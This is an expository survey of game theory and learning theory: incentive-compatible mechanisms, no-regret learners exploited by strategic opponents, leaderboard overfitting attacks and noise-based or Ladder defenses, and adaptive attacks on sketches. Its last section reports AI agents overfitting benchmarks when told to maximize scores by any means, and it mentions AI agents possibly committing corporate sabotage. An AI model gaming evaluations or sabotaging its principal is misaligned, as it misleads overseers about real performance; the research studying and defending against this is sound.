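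Whether a black-box reduction exists also depends on the objective. Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier show that none exists for makespan, the time at which the last of several machines finishes its jobs, even if the mechanism need only be BIC. Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2013), in *Understanding Incentives*, get around this by requiring the algorithm to optimize the original objective plus a weighted sum of the participants' values. For makespan, according to *Bayesian Truthful Mechanisms for Job Scheduling from Bi-criterion Approximation Algorithms* (2014), that means scheduling jobs when each assignment also has a cost.

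### Letting participants correct the algorithm

The second-chance mechanism of Nisan and Ronen needs no type distribution. Each participant submits a valuation and an appeal, a short program that proposes a different input for the algorithm. The mechanism runs the algorithm on the declared valuations and on every proposed input, picks the output with the highest total declared value and charges VCG payments.

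In the flawed auction that gives the item to the second-highest bidder, Alice can now declare her true $2 million and submit an appeal that lowers her bid to $1.5 million. The mechanism runs the algorithm on both inputs and chooses the appeal's result, because giving the item to Alice is worth more than giving it to Bob at $1.7 million. Alice no longer has to risk a false declaration. If everyone declares honestly, the result is at least as good as the algorithm's own output.

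Honesty is still not a dominant strategy, because Nisan and Ronen's earlier impossibility theorem covers every mechanism with VCG payments. They prove the weaker result that a participant can find an honest action that does at least as well as any lie it knows how to find. The proof assumes that the participant looks for lies only by studying the algorithm, not by predicting other participants' appeals. Its appeal can then try both the lie and the honest alternative and return the better result. The time limit on appeals must be proportional to the time the participant needs to compute its lies, so a participant with a more powerful search needs a longer limit. Without a limit, submitting the best possible appeal is a dominant strategy, but finding that appeal may be as hard as solving the original problem.

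### Bounding the damage when bidders lie

In an equilibrium, no bidder can gain by changing strategy alone. The price of anarchy is the optimal welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. A bound on this ratio holds at every equilibrium, however much the bidders lie.

A first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, shows how such a bound works. Suppose the item is worth v to the bidder who values it most. At an equilibrium, this bidder does at least as well as it would by bidding v/2. That bid either wins, for a profit of v/2, or loses to a bid of at least v/2, which the seller collects. Either way, the bidder's profit plus the seller's revenue is at least v/2. Welfare is the sum of all profits and revenue, so it is at least half the optimum. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) improves the half to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, which corresponds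 to a price of anarchy of 1.58.

*Price of Anarchy for Greedy Auctions* (Lucier and Borodin, 2009) applies this kind of reasoning to auctions that use a greedy algorithm. If the algorithm guarantees at least 1/c of the optimum with honest bids and winners pay their bids, the price of anarchy is at most c plus a term of order c²/eᶜ, which shrinks rapidly as c grows. Syrgkanis and Tardos put the bound at c + 0.58. Under that bound, manipulation can reduce the guaranteed share of optimal welfare from 50 percent to about 39 percent when c = 2, and from 1 percent to 0.994 percent when c = 100. When c is large, almost all of the possible loss therefore comes from the approximation.

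The bound also depends on the payment rule. If winners pay the lowest bid that would still have won, Lucier and Borodin prove a bound of c + 1, but only if no one bids above their true value. Even a Vickrey auction needs that condition. Suppose an item is worth $100 to one bidder and nothing to another, who bids $1,000 while the first bids zero. The second bidder wins for free, and the first could win only by paying $1,000, so this is an equilibrium with zero welfare. A truthful mechanism can therefore have an unbounded price of anarchy.

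The bounds of Syrgkanis and Tardos also hold when bidders bid in several auctions at once, as long as winning one doesn't make winning another more valuable. When the auctions run one after another and a bidder values only its best win, the guarantee for first-price auctions falls to about 32 percent. The bounds extend to bidders who learn by trial and error, if they end up with no regret over their past bids. Bidders who still have such regret can do worse than the bound.

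### Contracts with agents whose options are unknown

All of these theorems assume that the designer knows what the participants can do. In contract theory, a principal pays an agent for results without observing the agent's actions, and may not know every action the agent could take. Carroll proved in 2015 that linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of the output, are optimal for a principal who lacks this knowledge and wants the best guarantee.

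Suppose the principal knows of one action that produces $100 and costs the agent $16, and offers the agent 40 percent of the output. The known action would earn the agent $40 minus the $16 cost, or $24. The agent will choose an unknown action only if it earns at least $24 too, which requires an output of at least $60. The principal keeps 60 percent of that output, so she receives at least $36 whatever other actions the agent can take. No contract of any form guarantees her more in this example.

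The result assumes that no action can severely harm the principal. Suppose the agent receives 40% of what it produces, its pay can't go below zero, and it has a free action that produces $100 nine times in ten and loses $10,000 otherwise. The agent expects $36 from this action and prefers it to the known one, but the principal loses $946 on average. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, questions the assumption for AI agents and gives corporate sabotage as an example of a severely harmful action. The institute doesn't want to rule out comparable actions by an AI agent, and it lists how best to trade off the probability of harm against the model's usefulness as an open problem.

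## Proofs about online learners facing a strategic opponent

A principal who doesn't know what an agent can do may try to learn from experience, and so may a firm that bids in the same advertising auction every hour. Both must act before they see the other side's move, so they use an action's past payoffs to estimate its next payoff. The opponent partly controls the error in this estimate, because the past payoffs depend on its moves. An opponent can profit from this against some learning methods, while others provably cap the profit.

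### Learning with small regret

In the standard model of online learning, a learner picks one of k actions in each of n rounds and then sees what every action would have paid in that round. Write uₜ(a) for the payoff of action a in round t, which lies between 0 and h, and aₜ for the action the learner picked. Regret per round compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight:

Regret = max over a of (1/n) Σₜ [uₜ(a) − uₜ(aₜ)].

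A no-regret learner is one whose regret shrinks to zero or below as n grows, even if an adversary chooses the payoffs.

The obvious method, follow-the-leader, always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that this is optimal when the payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It fails completely against an adversary. Suppose the learner chooses between actions A and B and starts with A. The adversary sets the first payoffs to 0 for A and ½ for B, so the learner switches to B. From then on, the adversary assigns 0 to the leader and 1 to the other action, which reverses the lead every round. After 100 rounds the learner's total is 0, while either action alone would have given about 50. No deterministic method does better in the worst case, because the adversary can predict its choice and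 assign 0 to that action and 1 to every other.

The learner therefore has to randomize. A method known as exponential weights picks action a with probability proportional to (1 + η)^(U/h), where U is the action's total payoff so far and η is a learning rate. Per round, it loses at most ηh from overreacting to noise and h·ln k / (ηn) from the time it takes to find the best action. Setting η = √(ln k / n) makes the two losses equal and gives

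expected regret ≤ 2h√(ln k / n).

With ten actions (k = 10), payoffs between 0 and 1 (h = 1), and 10,000 rounds (n = 10,000), the bound is 0.03 per round. A learner that sees only the payoff of the action it took can achieve a bound of 2.63h√(k ln k / n), or about 0.13 in the same example.

These bounds cover the learner's own payoff, measured against the moves the opponent actually made. They don't limit what the opponent earns or account for how the opponent would have reacted if the learner had behaved differently.

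### A game in which zero regret is not enough

An opponent's natural benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly randomized, to which the learner best responds. The definition assumes that a learner with several best responses picks the one the opponent prefers. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that an opponent can earn very nearly this much per round from any no-regret learner. The opponent plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is the learner's only best one, and the learner soon settles on that response. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.

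A skilled opponent can therefore earn at least the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues built the following game to show that the opponent can sometimes earn more. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's. The 0.01 stands for a small number that depends on the learner's algorithm.

| Opponent's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
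| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent earns a positive amount only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the opponent commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the opponent −2. If it plays Bottom at most half the time, its expected payoff is 0 against Left, −2 against Mid and at most 0 against Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

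Now suppose the two play 1,000 rounds, and the opponent plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The learner follows historical totals and starts with Left. These are the totals that each action would have earned:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 |

Left leads for the first 500 rounds. Five rounds of Bottom erase its lead, and the learner switches to Right. Mid is now the best response by a full point per round, but its total payoff trails Right's by 495 because of the rounds when the opponent played Top, and it needs all the remaining rounds to catch up. The learner therefore stays with Right for 495 rounds, and the opponent gets 2 in each of them, for a total of 990, or an average of 0.99 over all 1,000 rounds. As the 0.01 is made smaller, the opponent's average payoff approaches 1 per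 round.

The learner's regret in this example is exactly zero. It earned 5 from Left against Top, lost 5 in the next five rounds and earned nothing from Right, for a total of 0. No single action would have earned more over the whole game.

Real algorithms randomize and switch more gradually, but the same plan works against every mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total is well behind the leader's. If an action trails by more than γn, the learner plays it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as n grows. Exponential weights and other popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based, and the opponent doesn't need to know which one it faces. Because the totals predict the learner's next move, they act as a state that the opponent can steer. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best way to steer it.

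A seller can also exploit this weakness in a buyer. Hartline describes an earlier result by Braverman and colleagues in which the buyer uses a mean-based bidding algorithm. By varying its mechanism over time, the seller can extract the buyer's entire surplus, which is more than a monopolist could earn from a buyer who best responds.

### Why swap regret caps the opponent

The learner in this game had no reason to regret playing Right throughout, but it had good reason to regret playing Right in the particular rounds when it did. Swap regret measures this. Let f be any rule that replaces each action with an action, possibly the same one. Then

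Swap regret = max over f of (1/n) Σₜ [uₜ(f(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)].

Ordinary regret is the special case in which f maps every action to the same replacement. Here, replacing Right with Mid and keeping Left would have gained 1 in each of 495 rounds, so swap regret is 0.495 per round.

A learner with vanishing swap regret keeps a separate set of payoff totals for the rounds in which it played each action. When it moves to Right in round 506, the totals in the set for Right are all zero. Each round of Bottom then adds −1 for Left, 1 for Mid and 0 for Right, so Mid leads after the first round. The learner soon changes to Mid, and the opponent loses 2 per round for as long as it keeps playing Bottom.

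Blum and Mansour showed how to build such a learner out of ordinary ones. In Hartline's presentation it works as follows:

1. Run k copies of a no-regret algorithm, one for each action. In every round, each copy recommends a set of probabilities over the actions.
2. Find probabilities p that reproduce themselves, so that drawing a copy according to p and then an action from that copy's recommendation gives each action its probability under p.
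3. Draw an action from p, and report the round's payoffs to each copy, scaled down by the probability of that copy's action.

Each copy then has no regret over the rounds it is responsible for, and adding up the copies' regrets bounds the swap regret. With suitable copies, the bound is 2h√(k ln k / n), or just under 0.1 in the earlier example with ten actions and 10,000 rounds. This is about three times the bound on ordinary regret.

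Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with vanishing swap regret. If swap regret is zero, each action b the learner plays must be a best response to the mix of moves the opponent made in the rounds where the learner played b, since otherwise replacing b with another action would have helped. The opponent therefore did no better in those rounds than if it had committed to that mix in advance, and by definition no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. This bound holds for every b, so it also holds on average over the whole game.

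Hartline extends the argument to learners whose swap regret is small but not zero. Let W(b, r) be the most the opponent can earn per round while the learner plays b and b is within r of a best response. This quantity is the solution to a linear program, which implies that some constant C satisfies W(b, r) ≤ SV + C·r for every b and r, where SV is the Stackelberg value. If the learner plays b in a share β(b) of the rounds, with average regret ρ(b) in them, then

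opponent's average payoff ≤ Σ β(b)·W(b, ρ(b)) ≤ Σ β(b)·[SV + C·ρ(b)] = SV + C × swap regret.

In the game of Top and Bottom, C is 2. To keep Right within r of a best response, the opponent can play Bottom with probability at most (1 + r)/2, which earns it 2r. The bound is then 2 × 0.495 = 0.99, exactly what the opponent collected.

### When ordinary regret suffices, and when C is large

Learners don't always need the stronger guarantee. In a constant-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a learner with regret r earns at least what its best fixed action would have earned against the opponent's overall mix of moves, minus r. The opponent gets the remainder, which is at most the Stackelberg value plus r. A learner with only two actions is also safe. Swap regret compares its play with three replacements: always playing the first action, always playing the second, or exchanging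 the two. The gain from the exchange is the sum of the gains from the other two replacements, so swap regret is at most twice ordinary regret. In the game of Top and Bottom, the learner has three actions, the smallest number with which a mean-based learner can lose in this way.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove a converse in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*. If a learning algorithm has total swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an opponent earns R/2 more in total than the Stackelberg value would give it. Their construction gives the opponent one move for each round of the bad sequence, which reproduces the learner's payoffs from that round. The opponent's payoff is half of what the learner would gain by making the best replacement. A learner that best responds cannot gain from any replacement, so the Stackelberg value is at most 0.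 An opponent that plays the moves in order recreates the bad sequence and collects R/2. A learner is therefore safe in every game of this kind if and only if its swap regret vanishes, although a learner without this property may still be safe in a particular game.

Even where the cap holds, it can be weak, because C depends on the game and has no upper limit. In Hartline's example, the learner earns ε if it plays Right against Up, and the opponent earns 1 if the learner plays Left against Up. All other payoffs are zero. A committed opponent earns nothing, since any chance of Up makes Right strictly better for the learner. But if the learner tolerates swap regret r, the opponent can play Up a fraction r/ε of the time while the learner plays Left, and earn r/ε per round, so C is 1/ε.

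With ε = 0.01, the opponent can earn 1 per round, the most the game can pay, even when the learner's swap regret is only 0.01 per round. For a learner designed for payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound 2h√(k ln k / n) falls to 0.01 only after about 55,000 rounds, and until then the theorem gives no limit below 1 on the opponent's earnings. Limiting the opponent to 0.01 per round takes about 550 million rounds. A learner that knew its payoffs never exceeded 0.01 could avoid this problem by setting h to 0.01, but not if the game had even one more outcome, worth 1 to the learner.

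### Learners with private information

In a Bayesian game, the learner has private information, called its context, that changes from round to round, such as a buyer's current need for a product. Mansour and colleagues prove that running a separate learner with no swap regret for each context can fail, even though it seems like a natural extension.

A small example shows why. The learner is in context 1 or context 2 with equal probability, and the opponent, who can't see which, plays X or Y. In context 2 the learner guesses the opponent's move, and both earn 1 if the guess is right. In context 1 the learner can either guess the move, again earning 1 if right, or take a sure 0.6. The opponent earns 1 in context 1 if the learner takes the sure payoff, and 0 otherwise. The opponent's best commitment is to play X 60 percent of the time. The learner then takes the sure payoff in context 1 and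 guesses X in context 2, and the opponent averages 0.8.

Suppose the opponent instead alternates between X and Y. The learner for context 2 may learn the pattern and guess right every time. The learner for context 1 may keep taking 0.6, which beats the 0.5 it would get from always guessing X or always guessing Y. Neither has any swap regret, and the opponent earns 1 in every round. The learner as a whole correctly predicted X in context 2 but didn't use those predictions in context 1.

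Mansour and colleagues close this gap by treating a complete plan, with one action for each context, as a single action. In the rounds with X, the plan "take the sure payoff in context 1, guess X in context 2" does worse than the plan "guess X in both", so the learner now has regret, which they call polytope swap regret. They prove that keeping this regret low caps the opponent at the Stackelberg value of the Bayesian game. However, ten actions and six contexts already give a million plans, and both the regret bound and the computing time of their general algorithm grow with the number of plans. Running a separate learner for each context takes less computation, but the cap is then what the opponent could earn if it also saw the context, which is 1 in the example.

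They could only conjecture that low polytope swap regret is also necessary, but they proved that a weaker condition, low linear swap regret, is necessary but not sufficient. Hartline adds that extensive-form games, where players can move several times within a round, also need a stronger condition than vanishing swap regret.

### Learners that can only optimize approximately

The algorithms so far keep a total for every action, which is impossible when the actions are delivery routes or ways of dividing 30 items among ten bidders. The learner must instead call an optimization routine to find the action with the best past total. A standard method first adds random noise to the totals so that an adversary can't predict the result. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) proves that, for a method of this type and under conditions on the game's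 structure, a routine with additive error ε adds about ε to the regret per round. The paper sets ε to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds, so that regret per round still vanishes as n grows. This is demanding, because over 10,000 rounds with payoffs up to 1, the routine has to come within 0.01 of a best total that may be in the thousands.

For many hard problems, the best fast algorithms guarantee only a fixed fraction of the optimum. An adversary can make such an algorithm useless to an online learner. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 in odd rounds and action B gives a reward of 1 in even rounds. Their total rewards stay almost equal, so an algorithm that guarantees half the optimum may return either action. It could return B in every odd round and A in every even round, leaving the learner with no reward. Adding noise to the totals doesn't help, because once the totals are large,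 both actions stay within a factor of two of the best even with the noise.

A better learning algorithm can't restore a true no-regret guarantee in general. Dudík and colleagues point out that a fast no-regret learner would yield a fast algorithm for the underlying problem with arbitrarily small additive error, because the learner's average payoff approaches the optimum when it is run repeatedly on that problem. If no fast algorithm can solve the problem that precisely, no fast no-regret learner exists.

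Kakade, Kalai and Ligett (2007), in *Playing Games with Approximation Algorithms*, therefore lower the benchmark to what the routine could have achieved in hindsight. For payoffs and a routine that guarantees a fraction α of the optimum,

α-regret = α · max over a of (1/n) Σₜ uₜ(a) − (1/n) Σₜ uₜ(aₜ).

For costs, α is at least 1 and the signs reverse. *Efficient Online Linear Optimization with Approximation Algorithms* (Garber, 2017) lists typical factors, such as 1.5 for finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities and about 0.88 for splitting a network to cut as many links as possible. If the best fixed route averages 100 kilometers, vanishing 1.5-regret allows the learner to average up to 150.

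Kakade and colleagues achieve vanishing α-regret with any such routine, provided payoffs are linear. Their learner updates an imaginary action that may not correspond to any real one. In each round it calls the routine repeatedly to find a random mix of real actions that does at least as well as the imaginary one, whatever the payoffs are. This takes about n calls per round in the worst case. Garber reduced the number to about √n · log n, and *Online Improper Learning with an Approximation Oracle* (Hazan, Hu and colleagues, 2018) reduced it to about log n. For n = 1,000,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the three methods need about a million, 14,000 and 14 calls per round.

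Dudík and colleagues show that their method works unchanged with two kinds of approximate routine. The first exactly optimizes a simplified objective whose value always lies between a fraction α of the true value and the true value itself. The second, a maximal-in-range algorithm, finds the exact best outcome on a fixed list. In both cases the learner has no regret on the simpler problem, whose optimum is at least a fraction α of the true one. With Dobzinski and Nisan's algorithm for identical items, the result is a fast learner with vanishing ½-regret. The constant is again large. For five bidders whose combined welfare is at most 5, the bound is about 1,800/√n per round, which drops below 0.1 only after about 325 million rounds.

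Low α-regret also gives little protection against a strategic opponent. Garber's theorems assume that the adversary fixes all payoffs in advance, which excludes an opponent who reacts to the learner. More fundamentally, a learner that earns half of what the best fixed action would have earned has no ½-regret but may have high swap regret. If the best action would have paid 1 per round and the learner got 0.5, then by the converse that Mansour and colleagues proved, there is a game in which an opponent earns at least 0.25 per round more than the Stackelberg value.

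Another remedy is to restrict the adversary. Consider a learner that must predict whether a number lies above an unknown cutoff. This is easy to learn from independent examples, but an adversary can always present a number from the range where the cutoff might still lie and force the learner to guess every time. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) requires the adversary to draw each case from a distribution that makes no case more than 1/σ times as likely as a fixed reference distribution does. Any prediction task that is learnable from independent examples then becomes learnable online, and the regret grows only with the logarithm of 1/σ if computing time is unlimited. A learner that uses an optimization routine and must choose its prediction rule before seeing the case needs computing time that grows at least as fast as 1/√σ.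 If σ is 1 in 10,000, the logarithm is about 9 and 1/√σ is 100.

Dudík and colleagues restrict the opponent in another way when they apply their method to a seller who adjusts an auction's rules from day to day. Their revenue guarantees assume that bidders are new each day or care only about the current auction. Otherwise, a returning bidder could bid low today to lower tomorrow's reserve price, the minimum the seller will accept. Dudík and colleagues suggest setting rules for groups of similar bidders, so that each bidder has less influence on the prices it later faces.

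## Proofs about tests that are queried again and again

People can exploit a test by querying it repeatedly. The true quantity is a model's average performance over all the examples it might be given, and the proxy is its average score on a finite sample of them. This proxy is accurate for questions chosen in advance, but it can fail when each question depends on earlier answers.

Suppose a test set contains n independent examples, and someone chooses k models before seeing any results. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 is likely to fall from its expected value. Adding up the failure probabilities of the k models gives

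Pr(any score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n).

With 4,000 examples and 1,000 models, all the scores are within 3.6 percentage points of the truth with 95 percent probability. With a million models, the margin is only 4.7 points. For any fixed margin, the number of models can grow exponentially with the number of examples.

The bound covers only the k models on the list. It does not guarantee a uniformly small error over all possible submissions, because one of them is the answer key itself, which scores 100 percent even if the labels are coin flips. Feedback on earlier submissions helps an optimizer move toward the key.

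### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine learning competitions that needs no knowledge of the subject. Each hidden label is 0 or 1, and the organizer reports the accuracy of every submission. The attacker does the following:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50 percent.
3. For each example, take the majority answer among the kept lists, and submit the result.

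With 4,000 labels, the scores of random lists have a standard deviation of 0.79 points. The attacker keeps the lists that score above 50 percent, which exceed it by 0.63 points on average, so a kept list has a 50.63 percent chance of being right on any given example. After 1,000 submissions the attacker has about 500 such lists. On a typical example about 253 of them are right, with a standard deviation of 11, so the majority vote is correct about 61 percent of the time. The best single list out of 1,000 would score about 52.6 percent.

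After k submissions to a test with n labels, the attacker's final score is about Φ(√(k/(πn))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When k is well below n, the gain over chance is roughly 0.23·√(k/n). When k equals n, the attacker scores about 71 percent.

The majority vote's true accuracy stays at 50 percent. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the competition had 12,000 labels. The public score used 4,000 of them, and the attacker didn't know which ones. On the other 8,000, the vote was right about half the time, like any random guess.

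Rounding the scores helps only if it is coarse. Blum and Hardt prove that a gain of order √(k/n) is possible whenever the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, or 1.6 points in this example. The competition platform Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is much finer than that.

Only the last of the 1,001 submissions depended on earlier answers, so a single adaptive step is enough. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, observe that answering with plain averages works for only about as many adaptive questions as there are examples. Collecting a fresh sample for every question has the same drawback, since the data needed grows in proportion to the number of questions.

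### Adding noise to the answers

Dwork and colleagues found a better defense in differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists developed to protect individuals in a database. A randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set O of outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

Here ε measures privacy loss. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0, replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 1 percent. The simplest way to meet the standard is to add random noise to an average.

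The protection against overfitting comes from three facts:

1. Anything that someone computes from private answers is also private. If the analyst sees the data only through such answers, the analyst's next question is itself the output of a private algorithm.
2. Privacy losses accumulate slowly. Over m answers, the total loss is at most mε, and for small ε it grows roughly with √m.
3. If a private algorithm produces a question, the question's average on the sample is, with high probability, close to its true average.

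If the organizer adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to every score in the leaderboard attack, the noise mostly determines which lists the attacker keeps. A kept list's average advantage falls from 0.63 points to 0.10. After 1,000 submissions, the vote scores about 51.8 percent, and reaching 61 percent takes 41 times as many submissions. But honest competitors also see scores that are typically off by several points.

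Dwork and colleagues prove that, with independent noise added to each answer, n examples are enough to answer roughly n² adaptive questions at a fixed accuracy. A more elaborate method, which coordinates the noise across questions, can answer exponentially many, but its running time grows with the number of possible examples, which is about 10¹⁵ when each example has 50 yes-or-no attributes.

### Releasing fewer answers

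An organizer can also answer fewer questions in full. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst has free access to a training set but can reach a separate holdout set only through the algorithm:

1. The analyst submits a question, such as a model's error rate.
2. Thresholdout compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout set.
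3. If they differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. Otherwise it returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The number of questions can be exponential in n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits stays below about n².

An experiment tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. An analyst selected 500 attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored more than 63 percent on an ordinary holdout set, though no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 percent. Thresholdout gave a valid estimate, within its threshold of 4 percentage points.

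The experiment used weaker settings than the proof requires. To guarantee an error of at most 5 points across 1,000 questions with 95 percent confidence, the theorem requires about 7 million holdout examples, even with a budget of one.

Blum and Hardt's defense, the Ladder, is simpler and needs no noise. If a submission beats the previous best score by a margin η, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score.

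The proof works by counting the score histories an attacker could have seen. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the best score can improve by η only about 1/η times. The whole history can be described by listing when the improvements occurred and what the new scores were. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 submissions, there are at most about 2¹⁸⁴ possible histories, compared with about 2¹²⁰⁰⁰ if the organizer published every exact score on 4,000 labels. Each history determines the attacker's next submission without further reference to the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to that submission. Adding up the failure probabilities gives an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

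No method can guarantee an error below order (log k/n)^(1/2), even when the submissions are fixed in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrowed the gap between this limit and the Ladder's original guarantee with a randomized version whose error shrinks as n^(−0.4). The original guarantee is weak for small tests. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 labels, it limits the error only to about 25 points. In the simulated attack, the Ladder's error was much smaller, no larger than expected from the best of k random lists.

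The following table compares the methods at a fixed accuracy:

| Method | What the analyst sees | Questions that n examples can support |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averages, fixed questions | Every score | Exponential in n |
| Plain averages, adaptive questions | Every score | About n |
| Independent noise | Every score, with noise | About n² |
| Coordinated noise | Every score, with noise | Exponential in n, but usually infeasible to compute |
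| Thresholdout | A correction when training and holdout scores disagree | Exponential in n, with up to about n² corrections |
| Ladder | The best score so far | Exponential in n |

If a participant can open M accounts, each with its own best score, the test set must grow in proportion to M to keep the Ladder's guarantee, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

### Why n² is a barrier

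Under a standard cryptographic assumption, *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive questions from n examples. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) lowers the limit to about n². Adding independent noise to each answer already allows about n² questions, so no efficient method can do much better in the worst case. Thresholdout and the Ladder exceed this limit because they don't return a fresh estimate for every question.

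In the worst case, the analyst already knows the true distribution of the data. Such an analyst has no honest reason to query the test, so these theorems constrain defenses against sabotage more than they predict what ordinary researchers will experience. Many general-purpose defenses ensure that nobody who sees their answers can easily find a question on which the sample and the population differ much. *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization* (2018) proves a tight lower bound on the error of any method with this property, a second barrier that does not depend on computing time.

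Other suspected limits have turned out to be false. *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) began as an attempt to prove that private answers to adaptive questions must have polynomially larger errors than private answers to fixed ones. During work on the proof with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model proposed an algorithm that refuted the conjectured bound. An extension of that algorithm became part of the paper's main result.

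### Sketches and data streams

A similar problem affects programs that summarize more data than they can store. A linear sketch compresses a long vector of numbers by multiplying it by a matrix with fewer rows than columns. If the matrix is random, the sketch can estimate the vector's Euclidean norm well for inputs fixed in advance.

But every such matrix maps some nonzero vectors to zero. Suppose the sketch of (x₁, x₂, x₃) consists of x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₃. The vectors (1, −1, 1) and (1,000,000, −1,000,000, 1,000,000) then both have the sketch (0, 0), so no estimator can tell them apart, although the second is a million times longer. Someone who doesn't know the matrix is unlikely to choose such a vector by chance, but the answers to earlier queries can help them find one.

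In *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (2012), Hardt and Woodruff prove that no linear sketch can withstand a polynomial number of adaptive queries about Euclidean length. For any given factor, their attack finds inputs on which the sketch often fails to estimate the length to within that factor. The attack works even if the sketch is almost as long as the data and the estimator has unlimited computing time. *The Cost of Compression* (2025) gives tight attacks that need a number of queries roughly quadratic in the sketch size.

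Using a new sketch for each query is safe, but *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (2022) calls this defense trivial because the memory grows in proportion to the number of queries. A streaming algorithm, which updates its estimate as data arrive, can do much better if the true answer changes only slowly:

1. Run several sketches with independent randomness, and publish the estimate from one of them.
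2. Keep repeating the published number until that sketch's estimate has moved by more than 10 percent.
3. Publish the new estimate, retire the sketch and switch to the next one.

Each sketch influences only one change in the output, so an adversary learns very little about it before the algorithm discards it. A count that grows from one to a million without ever falling can rise by 10 percent at most 145 times, so about 145 sketches are enough, however long the stream is. As with the Ladder, the guarantee depends on how often the output changes.

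*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) uses tools of this kind to solve many standard streaming problems against an adversary who sees every output. Its algorithms need more memory than the best non-robust ones, by a factor polynomial in log n and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted relative error. *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020) reduces this memory in many cases by using differential privacy to hide the sketches' random choices. For streams that only add items, a framework in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) reduces the overhead to roughly log n · log(1/ε).

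### Evaluations that select or train AI systems

A developer who uses scores on a fixed benchmark to choose between versions of a policy is an adaptive analyst, and so is an AI agent that uses a benchmark to improve its own code. The theorems about test sets bound the gap between the benchmark score and the average score on fresh tasks of the same kind. They don't bound the error from a judge that overrates some type of output, because the judge will overrate that type on fresh tasks too.

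Within that scope, the guarantee depends on how much feedback the agent gets. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop machine learning models using a version of the Ladder that reveals only whether a submission beat the previous best. With at most 50 submissions, about 14 million feedback histories can lead to a seventh improvement. On a test of 5,000 examples, their bound on the error is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. If the agent saw its exact accuracy each time, there would be 5,001⁴⁹ possible histories before the last submission, and the same calculation would give a bound of about 20 percentage points.

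In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, agents with one-bit feedback did at least as well on all eight datasets as agents that saw full scores. The agents that saw full scores also overfit little, which Bertran and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of successful strategies. Another agent could reproduce most of these strategies from a 32-token description. But when they gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Bertran and colleagues add that a model may have memorized test examples in pretraining, which would bypass any limit on feedback.

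*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same counting argument to agents that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round the agent proposes K changes and learns only which one, if any, the evaluator accepted. The evaluator divides a total error probability α among all possible histories, so that with probability at least 1 − α every accepted change is a real improvement. In 200-round experiments, up to 20.7 percent of the changes accepted by other methods were not real improvements. The paper's method accepted no such changes, and its final performance was within 0.04 points of the best.

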